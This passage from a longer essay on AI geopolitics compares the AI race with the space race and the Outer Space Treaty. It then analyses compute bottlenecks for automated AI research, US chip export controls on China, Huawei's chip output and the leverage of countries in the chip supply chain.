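DeepSeek did not lead to anything like NASA. Trump had announced Stargate, a privately funded data-centre project worth up to $500 billion, days before the crash, so R1 did not prompt it. Public money also plays a much smaller role than it did in 1958. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. An alarmed government today can offer companies lighter rules, quicker permits or tighter controls on what China can buy, which may be worth more to them than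 research grants. A year after the crash, Siegler called the episode a Sputnik moment "that sputtered" in *DeepSought*, though still a partial wake-up call.

Sputnik and DeepSeek's app both caused alarm because everyone could see them. Amateurs could pick up Sputnik's beeps, and anyone with a phone could try the app for free. Outsiders have no such way to observe a laboratory being automated, so the developer may be able to choose when to reveal its progress, such as during a week when Congress is debating a bill.

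### What the Moon landing bought

Kennedy wanted a contest that the United States could win, and in April 1961 he asked for a space programme "which promises dramatic results". McNamara and James Webb, the head of NASA, recommended sending people to the Moon for the prestige it would bring, according to the National Space Society's review of Teasel Muir-Harmony's history *Operation Moonglow*.

At its peak in 1966, Apollo took 2.2% of all federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. (NASA as a whole took about 4.4%, a figure people often give for Apollo alone.) Today, 2.2% of the federal budget would be roughly $150 billion a year. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the programme's total cost at $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The $9 trillion that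 Ferguson says the AI industry may invest over five years would pay for about 29 Apollo programmes.

The US government measured how the first Moon landing affected foreign opinion by polling people in six countries just before it and again within about three weeks after it. The U.S. Information Agency's *Effect of the Moon Landing on Opinions in Six Countries* (1969) found that American standing in science and space had risen considerably. General opinion of the United States improved a good deal in France, but barely in Britain, Japan or the Philippines. The pollsters did not ask this question in India or Venezuela. Roughly half of those interviewed thought the United States should spend more time and money on problems on Earth. These results are probably the most flattering the government could have obtained, since the pollsters went back while the landing was still in the news.

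President Nixon took advantage of the attention. Right after welcoming the astronauts home, he left for a tour of Asia and Europe code-named Operation Moonglow (Undark, 2020). The landing probably drew warmer crowds and made people more willing to listen to him. But a government could admire Apollo 11 and ignore American wishes without losing anything, because it had no use for the Moon.

The last Apollo astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, and NASA's budget proposal for 1974 recorded that the programme had met its objectives and needed no more funding. As of March 2026, Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* put the expected first landing of Artemis, the successor programme, in 2028, after about $105 billion of spending. No other country has put a person on the Moon in the 57 years since Apollo 11. Measured in years, that lead is far longer than any AI company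 could hope for, but it gave the United States no control over the Moon. American officials now talk about the need to return before China gets there.

Several recent writers reject the comparison because the race to the Moon had a finish line and AI has none. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises Washington for treating AI as a contest with a single winner. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) adds that victories in earlier races did not last long or mean much. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott argues that reaching orbit or the Moon gave the competitors closure, whereas AI improves continuously and nobody agrees on what AGI is. Scott concludes that the advantage of being first in AI may be short-lived.

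They are right that there is no finish line in AI, but Scott's conclusion does not follow from that. Apollo's advantage faded partly because the space race did have a finish line, and the United States stopped racing once it had reached the Moon. A leader in AI has no reason to stop. Apollo 11 also taught NASA a great deal about landing on the Moon, but a Saturn V rocket could not help design a better rocket the way an AI model can help design a better model. If this feedback improves the leader's models faster than rivals can copy them, being first could matter far more than it did in space. Otherwise, Scott is probably right.

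Prestige may still affect how governments behave. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of historical comparisons, cites work by Barnhart, who uses the space race to show how strongly prestige drives technological competition. Barnhart suggests that the rivalry between the United States and China could be similar. A state might therefore spend heavily to reach AGI first even if its analysts doubted that doing so would bring lasting power.

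### The Outer Space Treaty

The superpowers agreed on rules for space while they were still racing to the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space. It also bans military bases and manoeuvres, weapons tests and national territorial claims on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It doesn't ban ordinary weapons in orbit or nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target.

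FAS's *Outer Space Treaty* recounts that the Soviet Union had turned down an earlier Western proposal for a space inspection system, made in 1957 as it was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch Sputnik. From 1960 to 1962, the Soviet Union would accept limits in space only if the United States also gave up foreign missile bases. It dropped this condition after the two countries signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963. That October, the United Nations called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. The United States supported this without any provision for verification because it thought its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

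Both sides also gave up very little by signing the treaty. The United States had already said it did not intend to put such weapons in orbit, and missiles on land and in submarines were easier to control. The ban on claiming territory protected both countries, since neither could be certain in January 1967 of reaching the Moon first. The Space Review describes the negotiations as largely between the United States and the Soviet Union, although 115 countries had joined the treaty by 2024.

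Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, uses this history as a model. She calls AI "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms", as space was in the mid-twentieth century. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) replies that neither was ever truly blank. AI is certainly the less blank of the two, because companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars already depend on it, whereas no company in 1967 made money from using the Moon.

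Research automation mostly lacks the conditions that made the treaty possible. The United States and China both want faster AI research, neither can see how much of it the other has automated, and the leader may expect to stay ahead. The treaty is a better precedent for banning things that neither side plans to do. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises are worth having, but they do not limit the pace of AI research.

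### The Artemis Accords

A country with an attractive project can later fill the gaps that an early treaty leaves. The Outer Space Treaty bans national claims to the Moon but does not explicitly address mining it. In 2020 the United States drew up the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for countries that wanted to take part in its new Moon programme. Under the Accords, extracting resources does not in itself count as claiming territory, and countries can announce "safety zones" around their operations to avoid interference. Seven other countries signed on the first day, and more than 50 had signed by 2025. China and Russia have not signed and are planning their own lunar base.

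When the United States wrote these rules, no American had stood on the Moon for 48 years. Its influence therefore came less from having been first than from running a project that other countries wanted to join. It chose the text, and its partners could sign or stay out. Romer and Rosenthal described this kind of agenda-setting influence. The rival base project limits that influence by giving countries an alternative.

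A country whose companies had the best AI models could do the same by offering access to governments that accepted its rules on security, testing or exports. The offer would be more tempting than a seat on a lunar mission, because most governments have many more uses for a better model. But as long as Chinese developers give away models that are only months behind, a government that dislikes the terms can refuse them without losing much.

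### Depending on SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has more leverage over some governments than Apollo gave the United States. Its Starlink satellites provide internet access almost anywhere, and Ukraine's armed forces have relied on them since soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, explains that a satellite connection differs from a tank or a shell, which belongs to the buyer. The connection is a continuous service, and its owner can always decide where and how it works.

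Ukraine has experienced this more than once. In 2022, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage around Kherson, according to three people familiar with the command who were cited in a Reuters investigation (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic and got few explanations, according to The Asian Age (2025). SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate (Particle, *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*). In the separate, better-known dispute over Crimea, Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there. He later corrected this to say that coverage was already off and Musk had refused to turn it on.

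The most serious disruption came in October 2026. Averre reports that restrictions on Starlink and Starshield, its government version, interrupted battlefield communications for much of the month and left some of Ukraine's best interceptor drones practically useless. US allies were also angry. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) quotes one complaint: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it."

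Even the Pentagon has had trouble bargaining with SpaceX. In May 2026, during the war with Iran, the two fell out over a price rise for Starlink, with company officials arguing that the military should be paying more (Jeans, 2026, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*). The Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic, but it has no equivalent alternative to Starlink.

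Using this kind of power also drives customers away. By December, militaries were urgently seeking alternatives to Starlink, and *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) described the efforts of Ukraine and its allies. Ukraine had already tested the first satellite for its own network, after launching it on a SpaceX rocket. Averre doubts that the network will ever match Starlink's scale. Ending dependence on a dominant supplier can take many years and may require that supplier's help.

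AI is like Starlink when customers use a model over the internet, because the developer can cut them off at any moment. Segal warns that AI companies could do this to weaker states in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Foreign customers also have to worry about the company's government, as the American order of June 2026 showed. A model that runs on the customer's own computers, like the Pentagon's installed copies of Claude, is more like a tank, because the developer can't cut off access to it at will.

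Today most governments could replace one AI supplier with another far more easily than Ukraine can replace Starlink. Research automation could change that if it let one developer get well ahead of the others. Customers would build their work around a model with no close substitute, and an alternative that took three years to develop might be badly out of date when it arrived. A government that wants to avoid this has to secure a second supplier, or the chips to run models itself, before it comes to depend on the first.

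## The competition for chips and computing power

The claim that the AI race is a contest over compute can be tested with current data because that contest is happening now, whereas the nuclear and space comparisons use finished contests to predict how AI will turn out. People who make this claim argue that more compute means faster progress, and that whoever controls a chokepoint in the chip supply chain can set terms for everyone who needs chips. They usually add that such control delays rivals but also drives them to build substitutes.

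Automating research should make compute matter more. A company with a good enough model can run as many automated researchers as its chips allow, so hiring the best people gives it less of an advantage. Access to chips may then be the main difference between developers.

### Whether compute limits automated research

Developers use compute to train finished models, run experiments, and run the AI systems that do research. Most of it goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for training that did not directly shape a public product.

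Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it doesn't supply more chips for their experiments. If every idea needs a large test, the extra researchers will have to wait for chips. If they can choose experiments more carefully, or test ideas on small models, they can partly make up for the shortage. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, to measure how easily labour can replace compute. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses about $\sigma$% more compute per researcher. Compute and labour are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

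Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number. Their model keeps the usual equation for software progress but replaces research labour with research effort, $F$, which combines labour, $L$, with research compute, $K$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

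Here $\gamma$ is the weight of compute. If $\sigma$ is above 1, adding researchers can raise research effort without limit even with a fixed number of chips, and progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, as in the simpler model. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the number of chips limits research effort. For example, with $\sigma$ at 0.5 and equal weights, a company that started with equal amounts of compute and researchers could at most double its research effort by adding researchers. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

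The data cover 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

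Their second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so it counts experiments instead of raw compute. Computation became cheaper, but frontier training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies kept paying for them. This time $\sigma$ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

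The data cannot show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took it to be a third of each company's training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments. This proxy also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the resulting estimate in effect depends on whether headcounts responded to prices.

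The first estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

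The two results could both be partly right. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, though small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Whitfill suggests that $\sigma$ may fall over time, in which case progress would accelerate sharply for a while and then die down. That seems plausible, since automated researchers could begin by cutting wasteful experiments and would eventually be left with ideas that only a large run can test. Final training runs might also become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from a shortage of compute for experiments, and leaves both to future work.

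### Five times the compute

Suppose two developers have equally good AI researchers, but one has five times the compute. Each uses half its chips to run the AI researchers and half for experiments, so the larger developer has five times as much research labour and five times as much compute for experiments. The table shows the larger developer's research effort as a multiple of the smaller developer's, weighting compute and labour equally.

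| | Substitutes ($\sigma$ = 2.58) | Perfect complements ($\sigma$ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Same software, and models of the same size | 5 | 5 |
| The smaller developer's software runs ten times as many researchers per chip | 1.1 | 5 |
| Same software, but the larger developer uses five times the compute for each model | 5 | 1 |

With the same software and models of the same size, the larger developer is five times ahead under either assumption. If researchers duplicate each other's work, its progress will be less than five times as fast, for example about 2.2 times as fast with $\lambda$ at 0.5.

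Better software that gives the smaller developer ten times as many researchers per chip nearly closes the gap if researchers can substitute for experiments. If they can't, the software doesn't help, because the extra researchers have no experiments to run.

The last row shows how a compute advantage can fail to speed up research. If useful experiments have to be close to the size of the developer's largest model, a developer that builds models five times as large as its rival's needs five times as much compute for each experiment, so it can run no more experiments than its rival. Its models would still be more capable because they are larger, but its software would improve no faster.

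AI progress still depends on a growing supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress could keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain per point is 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. If that estimate is right, progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing today.

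### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The number of AI agents available to do research may therefore be growing faster than the number of experiments they can run, which would worsen any shortage of experiments.

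The leading AI developers are expanding their computing power faster than the overall market. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The leading developers can grow this quickly because other companies still use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production.

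The United States has most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15%, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, which would leave the United States about 69%.

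The difference is just as clear between individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and is now a common unit of comparison. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Where the supply chain is narrow

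A supplier can demand terms when its customers have no alternative and cannot wait. AI developers fall behind quickly if they wait. Chip sales grow about 2.5-fold a year, so a developer that could buy no chips for a year would end it with about 40% of the computing power of a rival that started with the same amount and grew at the market's rate.

Nvidia designs the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Its position is weaker with its largest customers, because some of them design their own. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

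Nvidia and Google rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC relies on lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Most of it comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung.

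These companies cannot easily use their positions for political ends because they need each other's business, but governments can do so by forbidding sales. Governments can also charge their own companies for permission to sell. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

China also controls a bottleneck, since it refines most of the world's rare earth metals. It announced sweeping export controls on them in October 2025 and suspended the controls the next month, after the United States agreed to suspend a rule that extended US export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A country that controls a bottleneck can therefore win concessions, but it has less leverage over an opponent that controls another one.

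Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Developers that rent chips from these companies need at least one of them, but can make them compete for their business. It is harder to make electricity suppliers compete, because a data centre can't move once a company has built it.

IFP cites a projection that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% in 2024, while new transmission lines take about ten years to plan, permit and build. State and local governments can also refuse permission, and New York has paused permits for the largest new data centres. Electricity is one of the few inputs to AI that China has more of than the United States, and it generates more than twice as much.

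### American controls at the end of 2026

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Until November 2026, however, Chinese companies could usually rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's best chips through cloud services in Thailand.

On 16 November, while Trump was preparing for talks with Xi, the Commerce Department announced a rule restricting remote access to powerful AI chips, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says it took effect on 19 November. The rule treats such access as an export and gives companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). World Socialist Web Site's *US imposes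 new chip sanctions aimed at China* (2026) says Chinese companies had been using data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia for this access.

The new rule does nothing about chips already in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, nearly nine times the power of the Horinger site. Chinese companies can also buy some chips legally. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

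### China's chip industry

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is far behind Nvidia. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, and even that depends on foreign parts. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

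This helps explain why IFP puts the US lead over China in producing AI compute at 50- to 100-fold, while Epoch's figures for the two companies imply about 26-fold. Epoch counts the foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled and leaves out other American designers such as Google.

Memory is the main constraint on Huawei now. As China produces more high-bandwidth memory, the weaker performance of each Huawei chip will matter more. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch doesn't expect Chinese versions until after 2030. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can.

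Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. It has linked 384 into one high-speed system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuitry, but its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

### The dispute over controls

IFP argues that a longer American lead would give the United States time to manage the risks of automated research. American companies could move compute from research to safety work without falling behind, and the government would have more to offer in negotiations with China. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times China's compute and a lead of about eight months. It wants to raise the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold by ending H200 sales to China, stopping smuggling and rental, and controlling more chipmaking machines.

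IFP supports the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography machines throughout China. SMIC still needs this older type of machine. IFP also backs a bill that would require AI chips to verify their location.

The gain from chips alone appears limited, judging by IFP's own figures. IFP expects a hundredfold compute advantage to add "several months" to the lead, and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add another seven. In the best case, it puts the total lead at over two years. The existing eight-month lead plus those seven months makes 15, so the chip controls would have to add more than nine months, which is longer than "several months" usually means.

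Faster research would also shorten the lead that a compute advantage gives. With training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, a follower with the same software as the leader and a tenth of the compute could train the same model about 15 months later. If automated research made software improve ten times as fast for both, the delay would shrink to about six weeks. The leader would be just as far ahead in capability but have far less time to make its models safe or to negotiate. A compute advantage is therefore most useful for managing risk before the acceleration begins.

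A lead over China also doesn't protect a cautious American company from its domestic rivals. The government or the companies would need an agreement that covers those rivals too before they could use the lead to proceed more cautiously.

The main argument against export controls is that they create the competitors they are meant to hold back. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, writes that controls may help Huawei, Cambricon and others in a way that subsidies never could. There is some evidence that Chinese chips are replacing Nvidia's in China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power after tighter controls paused official exports. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run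 popular models and are beginning to train them. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible.

Huawei's share of the Chinese market would rise when Nvidia's sales stopped, even if Huawei made no more chips. Its output matters more than its share, and that output is currently limited by a shortage of memory, not of customers. Letting Nvidia sell more to China would therefore add to China's computing power over the next few years without reducing Huawei's production much. Over a decade, however, the guaranteed customers and political support that export controls bring Huawei could pay for the factories and machines it lacks. The case for controls is stronger if automated research transforms AI before 2030 than if progress is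 slow, because China would have less time to build substitutes.

Controls may also harden the rivalry, because a Chinese government that sees the United States trying to hold back its economy has less reason to believe American promises of restraint. In November, Trump and Xi still talked about joint guardrails days after the new rule, which is mildly reassuring. Taiwan is a bigger worry. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, which gives it a strong economic reason to avoid a war there. Barring China from TSMC's best chips weakens that reason, at least for AI. A blockade of Taiwan would also be China's most obvious way to deny the United States chips, a strategy that was mostly ineffective in Sytsma's simulations once a technology lead reinforced itself.

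### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries depend on others for their best AI models and the chips to run them. Segal writes that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in one part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent. Some also hope that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it.

Countries that make essential equipment have the most bargaining power. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, South Korea has the memory companies, and Japan supplies many of the materials and machines that chip factories use. The United States needs their cooperation to keep its controls tight, and any agreement to track chips from the factory would need it too. But these countries have limited freedom to refuse. The MATCH Act would require the American government to negotiate with its allies and, if that fails,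 to impose the controls by itself. It can try this because foreign chipmaking machines contain American technology.

Countries that offer land and electricity are in a weaker position. Malaysia and Thailand could host data centres for Chinese customers only while Washington allowed it. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule. The Gulf states have both energy and money to invest, but the war in Iran has made them a riskier place to build. A host can still threaten to cut the power to chips already there, but doing so would scare off future investors.

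A large market gives governments leverage over AI developers as long as developers need revenue to pay for chips. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its citizens, and companies will accept many of them to keep the business. This leverage would shrink if a developer could earn more by using its chips for research than by serving customers.

Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, is more hopeful than Segal, who thinks middle powers may never catch up. Bego expects defence spending and fear of dependence to push more countries into building their own AI industries, which could produce a world with several competing centres. If investors lost faith in expensive frontier models, cheaper open ones would help smaller countries compete in applying AI. Bego and Segal may both be right, because Bego assumes fairly steady progress and leaves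 out AGI, while Segal's warning is about systems that rapidly improve themselves.

Whether faster AI research reduces the influence of countries that make chips and chipmaking machines depends partly on how easily researchers' work can substitute for computing power, the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. If automated researchers need ever more computing power for experiments, progress will depend on new chips, and these countries will become more important. If researchers can substitute for experiments, a leading developer could keep improving its models on chips it already has, and a threat to withhold the next shipment would achieve little. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could together stop the production of frontier chips, but all four rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to use that power against it.
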